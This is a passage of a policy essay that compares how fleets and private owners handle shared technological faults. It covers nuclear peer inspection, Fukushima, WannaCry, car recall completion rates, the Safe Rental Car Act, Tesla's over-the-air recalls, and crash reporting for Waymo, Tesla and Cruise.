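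This weakens aviation as an argument for the fleet path, especially when the technology is automated. GAO found that the pilot was a cause in 70% of fatal general aviation accidents from 2008 to 2010. If a robotaxi company and a private owner ran the same driving software, the company would lack most of the advantage that airlines get from professional crews. It might still have an advantage in maintenance, in choosing where to drive, and in having somebody whose job is to watch for faults.

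### Nuclear operators that police one another

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and part of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, a valve had stuck open in much the same way at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had made a similar mistake. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged, but nobody passed the lesson on to the crew at Three Mile Island.

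The companies that ran America's reactors responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, inspect each member. By around 2010, INPO was inspecting 104 reactors, run by 26 utilities at 66 sites, every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) quotes the chair of the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calling INPO's process "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does".

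INPO can embarrass people, though it can't fine them. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes an annual closed session at which the chief executives see all the plants ranked from best to worst. A poor score can also cost money, because the industry's collective insurer takes it into account. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that INPO, in its first 15 years, persuaded some companies to shut down plants, or delay starting them, until they had fixed particular safety problems.

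In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained why nuclear companies accepted oversight by their rivals. The public didn't distinguish between good and bad companies, so an accident at the worst plant could ruin the owner of the best one. "We sink or swim together", a nuclear executive told Claims Journal (2010).

Reactor owners also depend on one another financially. If an accident's damages exceed the plant's own $500 million of insurance, every other reactor owner must help to pay. Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or about $15 billion in total, before a possible 5% surcharge. A company with four reactors could therefore owe $632 million for an accident at another company's plant. Congress created this arrangement in 1975, when the maximum was only $5 million per reactor, but the companies did not start inspecting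 one another until an accident frightened them.

Mancur Olson's reasoning about lobbies helps explain why the arrangement was possible. A few dozen companies can notice when one of them neglects its share of the work, and their chief executives can all meet in one room. Private pilots are too numerous for that, and they have less reason to try, since a crash in one Cessna doesn't ground the others. Having few members helps an industry lobby against a regulator, but it can also help the industry police itself if its members fear one another's accidents more than they fear the rules.

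Camacho notes that the United States has had no nuclear accident since Three Mile Island, but this is limited evidence that oversight has worked well. American reactors have run for roughly 4,600 reactor-years since then. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a meltdown per year, the chance of seeing none would be about 63%, so the clean record can't show that the risk is below 1 in 10,000. It does make a risk of 1 in 1,000 very unlikely, because the chance of no meltdown would then be only about 1%.

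There was also a near miss in 2002, when workers at Davis-Besse, the same plant in Ohio, found that acid had eaten through the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. Neither INPO nor the regulator had caught it, and the regulator had recently let the owner postpone an inspection. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?*, by the watchdog group POGO, had already accused the regulator of letting serious safety problems fester for nearly twenty years.

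The public learns little from INPO's inspections. Its reports are confidential, according to slides hosted by CSIS, a Washington research institute. Companies may speak more frankly as a result, but outsiders can't check whether INPO is too lenient. The federal regulator still relies on INPO. Camacho reports that the regulator's chair has defended a plan for fewer government inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture.

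That culture may not extend to new companies. Membership is voluntary, and Camacho found that only one of nine companies in a government programme to build advanced reactors was in INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Some of the others said they might join. They have seen none of the benefits yet, and many have no plant to inspect. If dozens of new companies start running reactors, the group will be larger and its members will have less in common, and Olson would expect both changes to make policing harder.

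### Fukushima

Japan also had few nuclear operators, about ten companies running 54 reactors. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its backup power, and three reactors melted down. In July 2012, an independent commission set up by parliament called the disaster man-made and blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and Tokyo Electric Power, the plant's operator.

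The commission found that the company and the regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami high enough to reach the site could cut off all its power. The regulator knew that the company had not prepared for this but didn't make it do so. Earlier, regulators had decided that plants need not plan for a long loss of power, and then asked the operators to help write the justification. The main regulator was also part of the ministry that promoted nuclear energy.

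This is close to what capture theory would predict. Japanese operators also had a peer group. Tokyo Electric belonged to the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry formed after Chernobyl to share lessons, according to Nuclear News' *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026).

The United States and Japan both had few nuclear operators, and those operators had reason to fear a disaster elsewhere in the industry. The American operators built an intrusive inspectorate, while the Japanese operators helped their regulator overlook safety problems. The difference may be that the Americans had already had an accident at home, at Three Mile Island. It may also be partly luck, since no American plant has faced a tsunami like the one that hit Fukushima, but two countries are too few to tell.

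The tsunami wrecked one plant, but by May 2012 every reactor in Japan had stopped, because operators shut them for routine inspections and couldn't get approval or local consent to restart them. Nuclear power had supplied more than a quarter of the country's electricity. The reactors had different designs and owners, so nobody would have predicted a shared failure from the engineering alone, but they all depended on the public's trust in the people who were supposed to supervise them.

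### Cars

Americans were buying cars in the 1890s, but Congress did not require federal safety standards for them until 1966. By then the country had more than 90 million motor vehicles, and crashes were killing about 50,000 people a year. This looks like a clear case for regulating a product before millions of people own it.

The delay fits Smith and Wansley's argument that governments find fleets easier to regulate. The first federal standards for cars came through a fleet. A 1964 law required the agency that buys the government's vehicles to set safety requirements for them, and many of the later standards for all cars drew on those requirements. Rules that owners noticed every day fared worse. The government required 1974 models to refuse to start until the people in the front seats had fastened their seat belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement the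 same year.

But this doesn't show that private ownership caused the delay. Federal aviation rules date from 1926, only 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight. Passenger airlines barely existed then, and many pilots were individuals selling rides in old military planes. The aviation industry asked for regulation because it wanted the public to feel safe, whereas carmakers long blamed accidents on bad drivers. Beliefs about who was to blame may have mattered more than who owned the machines.

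Before the federal safety law of 1966, states already licensed drivers and required working brakes and lights, and engineers improved both cars and roads. Deaths per 100 million miles fell from about 24 in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966, a drop of roughly three-quarters, and have fallen by about three-quarters again since then. The easiest improvements probably came first, so the similar declines don't show that the federal standards did nothing. But the death rates alone don't show how many lives an earlier law would have saved.

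When Congress did act, it regulated what carmakers could sell. A handful of companies built nearly all American cars, so Congress didn't have to deal with 90 million owners. Scattered ownership is therefore not a major obstacle to a standard for new products, but it matters more for products that people already have. A standard for new cars doesn't change the old ones, and an owner could ignore a recall notice, while a pilot can't legally ignore an airworthiness directive.

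Shared faults reached private cars as well. Takata, a Japanese supplier, made airbags that could explode and spray metal at people in the car. Many competing carmakers installed them, so a driver who chose a different brand to be safe might have got the same part. The American recalls eventually covered about 67 million airbags.

### From mainframes to personal computers

In the 1960s a computer was typically a room-sized mainframe that a company or university rented from its maker. Most users never touched it. They handed in punched cards and came back later for the results. Specialists ran the machine and decided when to install the maker's software corrections. A breakdown stopped work for the whole institution, but somebody always knew what software the machine was running.

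Personal computers went on sale in large numbers in the late 1970s, and their owners took over the specialists' job, usually without knowing it existed. Software came on disks, and the maker often didn't know who had bought them. A fix might arrive with the next version, if the customer paid for that version. At first this did limited harm, because a fault in an isolated computer mostly hurt its owner. Once people connected their machines to the internet, an attacker could use one unrepaired computer to attack others.

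Software makers gradually took back the job of patching. Microsoft started a website for updating Windows in 1998, pushed people towards automatic updates from 2004, and with Windows 10 in 2015 made updates hard for home users to refuse. Individuals still owned their computers, but a single company could now patch most of them.

Machines outside that system remained exposed, as the WannaCry attack showed in 2017. On March 14, Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows. A month later, hackers published a tool for exploiting it, which they had apparently obtained from the US National Security Agency. On May 12, 59 days after the fix came out, WannaCry began using the tool to spread between computers. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and within days it had infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries.

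Britain's National Audit Office found that the attack had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and similar services in England. The health service's central technology body had warned trusts in March and April to install the fix. But each trust managed its own computers, and the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had followed the advice.

The hospitals hit by WannaCry had technical staff, so they don't fit the account that sometimes blames the attack on careless individuals. Their scanners and other equipment depended on old software, and an update that breaks a scanner can also harm patients. Some machines ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting in 2014. The hospitals' problem was that many separate operators each had to decide to install the fix, and nobody could decide for them or see who hadn't installed it. Home users who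 had left automatic updates on were mostly safe.

With both the 737 MAX and the Windows flaw that WannaCry exploited, one developer's fault reached many independent operators. Regulators knew where every MAX was and could ground them all, but nobody had a list of the unpatched Windows computers or the power to switch them off. The attack slowed partly through luck, when a security researcher registered a web address he had found in WannaCry's code and this turned out to stop it from spreading. However, Microsoft had a patch ready before WannaCry did any damage, whereas the MAX had flown for months with a known danger and no fix.

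### What four histories can establish

The table puts the cases side by side, with airlines and private pilots in separate rows.

| | Operators | What the overseer could see | How operators corrected a fault | Worst shared failure described here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airlines | Dozens of large companies | Pooled flight data, which airlines volunteer | Binding directive | Two MAX crashes, then 387 planes grounded |
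| Private pilots | Hundreds of thousands | Accidents, but not hours flown | Binding directive, with a yearly check | None comparable |
| Nuclear plants | 26 American companies, about 10 Japanese | A great deal, though much of it stayed confidential | Orders from regulators, pressure from peers | All of Japan's reactors stopped |
| Cars | Tens of millions of owners | Crashes and deaths | Recall notice that owners could ignore | Takata airbags in many brands |
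| Personal computers | Hundreds of millions of owners and organisations | Very little | Optional update, later often automatic | WannaCry |

Cases like these are useful for refuting general claims. Fukushima shows that having few operators isn't enough for good oversight. Airworthiness directives show that a regulator can impose a repair on private owners, although this took licensed pilots, registered aircraft and yearly inspections, and private computer owners would be unlikely to accept similar requirements.

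These cases are poor evidence that having few operators leads to strict oversight. Nuclear plants have few operators partly because they are dangerous and expensive, and they have strict oversight for the same reason. Danger could therefore explain both, even if neither causes the other. An airliner crash also makes headlines around the world, while a hacked computer may go unnoticed even by its owner, so regulators might watch airlines closely no matter how many there were.

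The choice of cases also adds bias. Fukushima and WannaCry are famous because they went badly, and INPO because it was a surprising success. A fair sample would include technologies that spread through a few operators, or through millions of people, with results that drew little attention. Even then, four cases would be too few to estimate how often either kind of spread leads to trouble.

The comparisons within one technology are the most informative because they hold more things constant. Corporate and personal flying share a regulator and airspace, and their fatal accident rates differ by a factor of 27 or more. That exceeds the ninefold improvement the single operator needed in the earlier example of a city with one robotaxi company. But most of the difference in accident rates seems to come from pilots, aircraft and missions, and nobody has measured how much, if any, comes from the regulator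 having fewer people to watch.

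## Recall records: how many defective cars get repaired in fleets and in private hands

Car recalls allow a more direct comparison of fleets with individual owners than aviation does. A single recall often covers both rental cars and privately owned ones, so the car, the fault and the repair are the same for both groups. American carmakers must count how many of the cars in each recall they have repaired.

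### How a recall works

A recall starts when a manufacturer reports a safety defect, or a breach of a federal safety standard, to its regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Within 60 days the manufacturer must mail a letter to every registered owner, even if it has no repair to offer yet. The repair is free, but for most faults the owner has to take the car to a dealer. Every quarter the manufacturer reports how many of the recalled cars it has fixed. The completion rate is the share of recalled cars that have been fixed.

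NHTSA's *Improving Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2026) gives an average completion rate of 65.8%, weighted by recall size, for vehicle recalls that began between 2012 and 2022. The average covers only recalls with at least five quarters of reports, so about a third of the cars were still unrepaired after more than a year.

The repair rate is much higher for cars up to three years old, at around 87%. Their owners usually go back to the dealer for servicing, and the dealer knows how to reach them. As a car ages, it changes hands and its owners visit the dealer less often.

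(Some of the missing third is no longer on the road. In the recalls of Takata's exploding airbags, manufacturers classed up to 30% of the cars as unreachable, for reasons that included scrapping and export.)

### Why private owners leave cars unrepaired

Many owners never receive recall notices. Manufacturers buy names and addresses that come from state registration records, and in older recalls up to 30% of the unrepaired cars change owner or address every year. Door-to-door canvassers in one pilot project found that nearly half of the registration details were wrong. One manufacturer found that about 45% of owners with unrepaired cars might not have been receiving its notices.

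Other owners get the letter and don't act on it. Some take it for a scam or an advertisement. In interviews about the Takata recalls, many people thought the airbag might fail to inflate, when the danger was that it would explode. About 40% of owners in a 2018 survey gave inconvenience as their main reason for not getting a repair. A family with one car may have no other way to get to work while the car is at the dealer.

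NHTSA can order a manufacturer to send more letters, but it cannot make consumers get the repair. Dealers may not sell a new car with an open (unrepaired) recall, but they may generally sell a used one.

Recall letters from state motor vehicle departments produced repair rates two to three times as high as the manufacturers' own letters, apparently because people trusted the sender. When one manufacturer worked with a car auction house, where the cars were already on site and repairs didn't inconvenience an owner, they repaired about 90% of the recalled cars traded there. This suggests that much of the problem with private cars is finding them and getting them to a mechanic.

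### Rental cars in the same recalls

A rental company has few of these problems. It knows which cars it owns, has staff to take them to a mechanic, and can give the customer a different car. In November 2010 NHTSA began an audit of how completely and how quickly rental companies had recall repairs done. It asked Ford, Chrysler and General Motors for figures on fifteen recalls.

For ten of the General Motors and Chrysler recalls, Ross and Rhee (2011), in *Are You Playing Rental Car Roulette?*, reported the average share of cars that each company had repaired after 90 days. It was 65% at Enterprise, 53% at Avis/Budget and 34% at Hertz. (Enterprise's figure looks the same as the 65.8% for all vehicle recalls, but it took Enterprise three months to get there and the average owner more than a year.)

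Only a comparison within the same recall can show whether fleets did better than other owners. The General Motors file, published by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, makes this possible. The table shows completion rates after 90 days. The column for all rental companies pools those with more than 25 of the recalled cars.

| Recall | Enterprise | Avis/Budget | Hertz | All rental companies | Other owners |
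|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09V-073: shift lever indicator | 57% | 26% | 33% | 46% | 41% |
| 10V-018: sticking accelerator pedal | 90% | 92% | 82% | 91% | 65% |
| 10V-024: trapped accelerator pedal | 66% | 64% | 65% | 63% | 35% |

(Hertz had only about 30 cars in each of the two pedal recalls. In a fourth recall, Enterprise did much worse than other owners, but it had just 28 of the cars.)

Recall 10V-018 is the best evidence that fleets can repair a larger share of their defective cars than other owners do. After 30 days, rental companies had repaired 77% of theirs, compared with 46% for everyone else. All the cars were Pontiac Vibes from the 2009 and 2010 model years, so the difference wasn't simply due to rental companies having newer cars.

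The other pedal recall covered the same 70,805 Vibes five months later. Rental companies again repaired a far larger share of their cars than other owners did, but completion rates were lower than in the first recall, by 28 percentage points for rental companies and 31 for other owners. The kind of recall therefore mattered about as much as who owned the car. During the first recall, Toyota, which had developed the Vibe with General Motors, was getting heavy news coverage for sticking pedals, which probably made both groups take that recall more seriously.

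In the shift lever recall, Avis/Budget and Hertz did worse than private owners, and the rental companies as a group were ahead only because of Enterprise. A year after the recall began, Avis/Budget's completion rate was 35%, compared with 62% for other owners.

The rental companies objected to these figures. In Enterprise Holdings, Avis Budget Group and Hertz's *NHTSA Audit Query of November 18, 2010 re* (2011), a joint letter to the agency, they explained that they sell cars much faster than other owners, mostly at auction or to dealers. The records still list the rental company as the owner until a new owner registers the car. On the day one Ford recall began, Ford's database showed Budget with 1,259 of the affected cars, but Budget had already sold 1,099 of them. If Budget then repaired all 160 cars it still had and nobody repaired the others, its true completion rate would be 100%, but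 the records would show 13%.

This is a serious problem with the data, but it probably can't explain Avis/Budget's result in the shift lever recall. Records listed the company as the owner of 11,018 of the cars when the recall began and 9,093 of them 90 days later. According to the letter, registration data typically lag by a month or two, so most of those 9,093 cars probably still belonged to Avis/Budget. Even if all 2,882 repaired cars were among them, the company had repaired only 32% of them. The companies also wrote that some repairs went unrecorded because nobody filed a claim, and the published figures don't show how often that happened.

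NHTSA called the rental companies' record "neither complete nor consistent" when it closed its *Fleet Vehicle Recall Completion Audit* (2015). That seems right. A company that runs thousands of cars can have them repaired quickly, as the first pedal recall shows, but it earns nothing from a car in the workshop, and before 2016 no federal law stopped it from renting the car out unrepaired.

### The Safe Rental Car Act

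In 2004 two sisters, Raechel and Jacqueline Houck, rented a Chrysler PT Cruiser from Enterprise in California. The car caught fire and hit a truck, and both sisters died. Chrysler had recalled the car a month earlier because leaking power steering fluid could start a fire under the hood. According to the family's lawyer, Enterprise had rented out the unrepaired car three times in that month. Ross and Rhee report that Enterprise eventually admitted negligence and had to pay the family $15 million.

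Congress named a law after the sisters in December 2015. *Safe Rental Car Act* (Brown, 2016), written for the rental trade, explains that the law applies to any company that uses an average of 35 or more vehicles for rental. After receiving a recall notice, a company has 24 hours to stop renting, selling or leasing the affected cars in its possession, or 48 hours if the recall affects more than 5,000 of its vehicles. The cars must stay off the market until they are repaired. If the manufacturer has a temporary fix, the company may rent out cars that have received it but may not sell them.

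The law has gaps. It exempts anyone who rents out 34 or fewer cars, and it doesn't require a company to call back a car that a customer already has. The deadline for acting on a recall starts only when the written notice arrives, which can be weeks or months after the recall became public. Many notices also go to the wrong company. An executive whose business owned three rental brands told Brown that about 80% of the notices it received were mistakes, mostly for cars it had already sold.

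Still, federal officials can enforce this law by visiting a rental company, asking for its records, and comparing the list of recalled cars with the list of rentals. A violation can bring a $5,000 penalty, and a series of violations up to $35 million. The law also gives companies a financial reason to repair recalled cars quickly, because a car now earns nothing until the repair is done. Before the law, it earned money until the company took it in for repair.

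A similar ban on driving an unrepaired private car would be much harder to enforce. Private owners keep no rental records for an inspector to check, and they don't lose revenue when the car sits idle. Many would lose their only way to get to work. NHTSA notes that owners of older cars more often have low incomes, so a ban would hit them hardest.

But other countries have found a way to do it, through vehicle registration. Germany withdraws the registration of cars whose owners ignore a recall. Australia and Japan temporarily refused to register cars with unrepaired Takata airbags, and Australia reached a completion rate of 99.9%. (Australia also put legal duties on the carmakers, so the ban may not account for all of this.)

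California won't renew a car's registration if the owner has ignored a recall for excess emissions. Federal and state bills to do the same for safety recalls failed. The means to enforce such a rule already exist, so the bills' failure fits Smith and Wansley's argument that politicians are wary of imposing burdens on car owners.

Maryland's rule falls between these two approaches. Taxis, limousines and cars that people drive for Uber or Lyft may not operate there with an open safety recall, and the state checks for recalls when it first licenses the vehicle and every year after. Many of those drivers own only one car, but like a rental company, they need the state's permission to do business, and the state can withhold it.

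It is unclear how well the American rental law has worked. NHTSA cited the new law as its reason for closing the audit, so the audit produced no figures on how many recalled cars were repaired after the ban took effect.

### When the repair comes over the air

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about 2 million cars because of Autopilot, a system that steers and controls the car's speed while the driver is supposed to stay attentive. The recall covered nearly every Tesla in the United States, including models from 2012. Almost all the cars could get the repair as an over-the-air update.

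NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows how this went:

| Counted up to the end of | Cars repaired, out of 2,031,220 | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | 1,821,966 | 89.7% |
| June 2024 | 1,917,593 | 94.4% |
| December 2024 | 1,993,517 | 98.1% |
| December 2025 | 2,007,492 | 98.8% |

The first count came 110 days after Tesla filed the recall. By then, Tesla's customers had almost matched the rental companies' best recall in the General Motors file, in which 91% of the cars were repaired after 90 days. Individual owners nearly caught up with the fleets because they no longer had to do much to get a car repaired.

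Tesla owners seem about as diligent as other owners when a recall requires a physical repair. In 2023, Tesla recalled about 16,000 cars for faulty seat belts, which software can't fix, and the Washington Times (2024) reported that the company had to send out service workers. In NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates*, that recall stood at 87.4% after eight quarters, when the Autopilot recall was at 98.8%. NHTSA warns against comparing recalls because parts shortages and other circumstances differ, but young cars usually reach about 87% too.

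Tesla (2025) told NHTSA that it wouldn't write to the owners in one small recall, because all 25 cars had installed the new software before the letters were due.

These results weaken the case for fleets. A Tesla's private owner is its operator, but Tesla is the provider and can change the software in every car. For faults that software can fix, this central control seems to matter more than how many people own the cars. Cars that update themselves are easier to repair, even when they belong to two million households, than a rental company's cars that need a mechanic.

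A rental company still has one advantage: it can take cars out of use when no repair exists. Until someone writes an over-the-air update, each private owner decides whether to keep driving.

### Delivering an update and removing the danger

A completion rate of 98.8% means that nearly every car received the remedy. It says nothing about whether the remedy worked.

The fault in Autopilot was unusual because it involved the driver. NHTSA had found at least 13 crashes with deaths in which drivers appeared to have misused the system in foreseeable ways. Tesla's own recall filing conceded that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy therefore had to change how people behaved, and Tesla tried to do this in five ways:

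- An optional setting let drivers start Autopilot with one pull of the stalk. With it on, a driver who accidentally overrode the steering would also switch off the cruise control, and the car would slow down noticeably.
- Autopilot checked more strictly that drivers were paying attention when they approached traffic lights and stop signs away from highways.
- It also monitored them more closely just after they switched it on.
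- Drivers who repeatedly ignored warnings lost the use of Autopilot for a week.
- On two models, the warnings appeared in larger type and higher on the screen.

On April 25, 2024, NHTSA opened query RQ24009 into whether the update was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in cars that already had it. In nine, the front of the car hit something in its path. In six, the car skidded or otherwise lost control on a slippery road. In the other five, the driver had accidentally overridden the steering while the cruise control stayed on.

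The optional setting was meant to prevent that last kind of crash. But NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, says the setting was off by default in cars that received the update. Owners had to find it in a menu and could switch it off again, even while driving. When NHTSA's testers covered the camera that watches the driver, they could find no difference in when the old and new software began giving warnings. Fortune (2024) quoted Phil Koopman, who studies automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, as saying that Tesla had tried to do as little as possible.

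The 20 crashes prove that the update didn't eliminate the danger, but they don't show whether it reduced it. For that, one would need to know how often the same cars would have crashed without the update. NHTSA asked Tesla for the figures that would help to answer this, including the miles that people had driven each week using Autopilot, with and without the remedy. As of early December 2026, more than two and a half years later, the agency does not appear to have published a conclusion. (The query leaves out Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable system, which NHTSA is investigating separately.)

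Over-the-air remedies can work well when the fault is in the car and the fix doesn't depend on drivers changing their behavior. Some Teslas from the 2023 model year could lose power steering because excess voltage damaged a circuit board, and the company sent out new software to prevent it. Quartz (2026) reported that NHTSA closed its investigation of about 376,000 of these cars in June 2026. Jiemian News' *美国监管部门关闭针对特斯拉Model 3及Model Y转向失控调查* (2026) reported that complaints had fallen markedly after the update.

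Workshop repairs fail too. Ford had dealers update the software in some Maverick pickups because the rear-view camera could freeze. In October 2026, NHTSA opened a query after owners complained that their cameras still froze.

By a rough calculation, a workshop repair that removed all the danger from 65.8% of cars would do as much good as an over-the-air update that removed about two-thirds of the danger from 98.8% of them (0.658 ÷ 0.988 ≈ 0.67). If the update removed less than that, it would leave more danger on the road despite its much higher completion rate, and a regulator who tracked only completion rates would not notice.

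Remote updates can also make it harder for a regulator to follow what has changed. NHTSA found that Tesla had sent out other updates to reduce crashes on wet roads and in turn lanes without including them in the Autopilot recall, and it asked why. The power steering update began to reach cars in October 2023, but the regulator's formal record of the fault began only when Tesla filed the recall in February 2025, 16 months later. Drivers were presumably better off getting the software early.

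Running the cars as a fleet would solve part of the Autopilot problem, since a robotaxi has no driver who can misuse the system or switch the remedy off. But the remedy may still not work. Waymo had updated all its affected cars by November 17, 2025, to stop them from passing stopped school buses, yet NHTSA opened a query a year later because most of the reported incidents had happened after that date.

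## Observation: self-driving in robotaxi fleets and in privately owned cars

Waymo owns and runs every car that carries its driverless system. Tesla sells its most capable driving software, Full Self-Driving, mainly to people who own their cars. NHTSA regulates both companies, so comparing them is the closest we can get to a direct comparison between a fleet and individual owners.

Waymo's robotaxis and privately owned Teslas differ in more than ownership. Tesla's Full Self-Driving can steer, brake and change lanes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake, whereas a Waymo has nobody in the driver's seat. If a Tesla starts to run a red light and its driver brakes in time, there is no crash and probably no record outside Tesla. A Tesla crash often means that the software and the driver both failed, so comparing the two companies' crash counts would mean comparing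 software plus a human with software alone.

Teslas with Full Self-Driving also far outnumber Waymo's cars. NHTSA counted 2,882,566 such Teslas in October 2025, about 640 for every car Waymo had a year later. Many of their owners never use the software; Tesla reported about 1.1 million paying customers worldwide at the end of 2025. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, according to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. It chooses its roads and maps an area before it offers rides there, while a Tesla owner can switch on the software almost anywhere.

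Public data aren't enough to correct for these differences, so they can't show which cars are safer. They are more useful for comparing how people found out about a fault and what they could do about it.

### What the companies have to report

In June 2021 NHTSA ordered companies that make or operate automated driving and driver-assistance systems to report certain crashes. The order covers any crash in which the system was on at some point in the preceding 30 seconds, so a company still has to report a crash if the software handed control back just before the impact. NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025. Since then it has worked roughly like this:

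| What happened | Driverless Waymo | Private Tesla using Full Self-Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a car hit a pedestrian or cyclist | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| Property damage above $1,000 but nothing worse | Report, in some cases only monthly | No report |
| The car broke a traffic rule but hit nothing | No report | No report |

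The last row left out the incidents in which Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that these incidents caused no collisions or injuries. If so, the order did not require Waymo to report them, even though construction workers might have been in the lanes.

The public heard about the problem from a passenger. When Waymo paused its freeway rides in May 2026, it cited "recent technical learnings" but no particular incident. SFist (2026) noted that several media outlets had linked the pause to a video by a rider, who wrote that the car had driven through cones and sped away from the police. Waymo's recall filing a month later disclosed that seven of its cars had entered lanes under construction on the same day in May, after six similar incidents in Phoenix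 in April. Federal recall rules thus led to the disclosure of incidents that the crash-reporting order had missed, but only after Waymo had decided that the fault was a safety defect.

NHTSA publishes the crash reports, but companies can ask it to withhold as confidential the software version, whether the car was driving in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash. In the data published through 2025, Tesla withheld all three, while Waymo generally left its descriptions public. Readers can therefore learn from a Waymo report that, for example, another driver hit the car from behind while it waited at a light. Tesla's reports include where the crash happened and how badly people were hurt, but not what the software did.

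The order doesn't require companies to report how far their cars have driven either, so the reports alone can't give a crash rate. Waymo voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage and says its cars are in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure that *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) presents alongside the company's latest recalls. Outsiders can check the number of crashes behind that claim against the federal reports and dispute the choice of human drivers for comparison, but they have to trust Waymo's mileage figures. Tesla also publishes crash rates for Full Self-Driving, using its own definition of a major collision, but outsiders can't reproduce those rates because the crash descriptions are withheld.

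Tesla doesn't learn of every crash involving its cars. When NHTSA closed its investigation of Autopilot in April 2024, it found that Tesla mostly received crash data when an airbag or a similar device had fired, and that airbags inflate in only 18% of the crashes that police record. In August 2025 the agency opened an audit because Tesla had filed many crash reports months late. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection and said it had fixed it.

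Waymo is therefore easier to monitor than Tesla, but mostly for reasons that a regulator could change. NHTSA could require both companies to report mileage and refuse to treat crash descriptions as confidential. It could also require cars that already download software to upload a record of each crash. Private ownership itself makes monitoring harder when an owner objects to sending the data or the car has no connection.

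### What Cruise left out

Even when an operator has more data, a regulator may not get it. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman, throwing her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise employees met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles the next day and played a video of the crash. The department later said it had seen only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise maintained that it had played the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired to investigate concluded that employees had meant to rely on the video to disclose the dragging, that a bad internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing it properly, and that nobody had told them about the dragging. More than 100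 Cruise employees already knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of the written reports it sent NHTSA under the crash-reporting order.

The state department said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide two days later. In November the company recalled the software in 950 cars. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

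Cruise had recorded the crash in detail but did not report all of it, much like the operator in the earlier invented example that sees every fault but passes on one in twenty. A second agency with its own information corrected the omission, and the suspension came 22 days after the crash. Once the state knew, its response was about as severe as any company could fear. That may make other operators more careful about what they leave out, at least when they expect somebody else to find out.

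Private ownership doesn't automatically give crash victims access to the car's data. In April 2019, a Tesla using Autopilot killed a woman in Florida. The car uploaded data to Tesla within minutes, but during the lawsuit the company said it couldn't find the data. An expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer, and in 2025 a jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The expert found this second copy in a car that Tesla didn't own, whereas after a robotaxi crash the company has both the server and the car.

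### Waymo's freeway problem

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the form in which Waymo described its first freeway recall, gives the company's own account of events from April to June. For the later incidents, this section relies on *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Rivers and Wilkins, 2026), which describes the company's November filing.

| 2026 | What happened |
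|---|---|
| April 11 and 19 | In six incidents in Phoenix, cars drive past ramp closure signs into construction zones |
| April 20 | Waymo's safety committee starts its review and restricts freeway driving until it has made operational changes |
| May 18 | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes under construction |
| May 19 | Waymo restricts freeway driving again |
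| June 8 | Waymo decides to recall the software in 3,871 cars |
| June 16 to 29 | Every driverless car gets new software, and freeway rides resume on June 25 |
| October 1 to November 6 | Waymo's cars are involved in eight more closed-lane incidents |
| November 6 | Waymo updates the software to reduce exposure to closed lanes |
| November 9 | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| November 11 | California bars Waymo from its freeways |
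| November 19 | Waymo files two recalls, each apparently covering all 4,488 of its cars |

(News accounts disagree about when three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. The incident dates in the table follow Waymo's filings.)

In June, Waymo installed the remedy in its whole fleet in 13 days. Rental companies didn't finish within 90 days even in their best recall. Waymo didn't have to persuade anyone to get the remedy installed, and on the recall form it entered "No Dealers" and "No Owners" in the fields for when the manufacturer will notify them.

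But the remedy did not end the problem. The filings list 13 incidents from before the June recall and 11 from after it. Waymo sold freeway rides for about six months before pausing them in May, and for about four and a half months between June and November, so the monthly rate of listed incidents was roughly the same before and after the fix. The fix may still have helped, because Waymo's fleet was growing, the April restrictions had already reduced its freeway driving for a time, and the June filing refers to "other events" that it doesn't count. Judging whether the software improved would require the number of construction zones Waymo's cars encountered in each period, which the company hasn't published.

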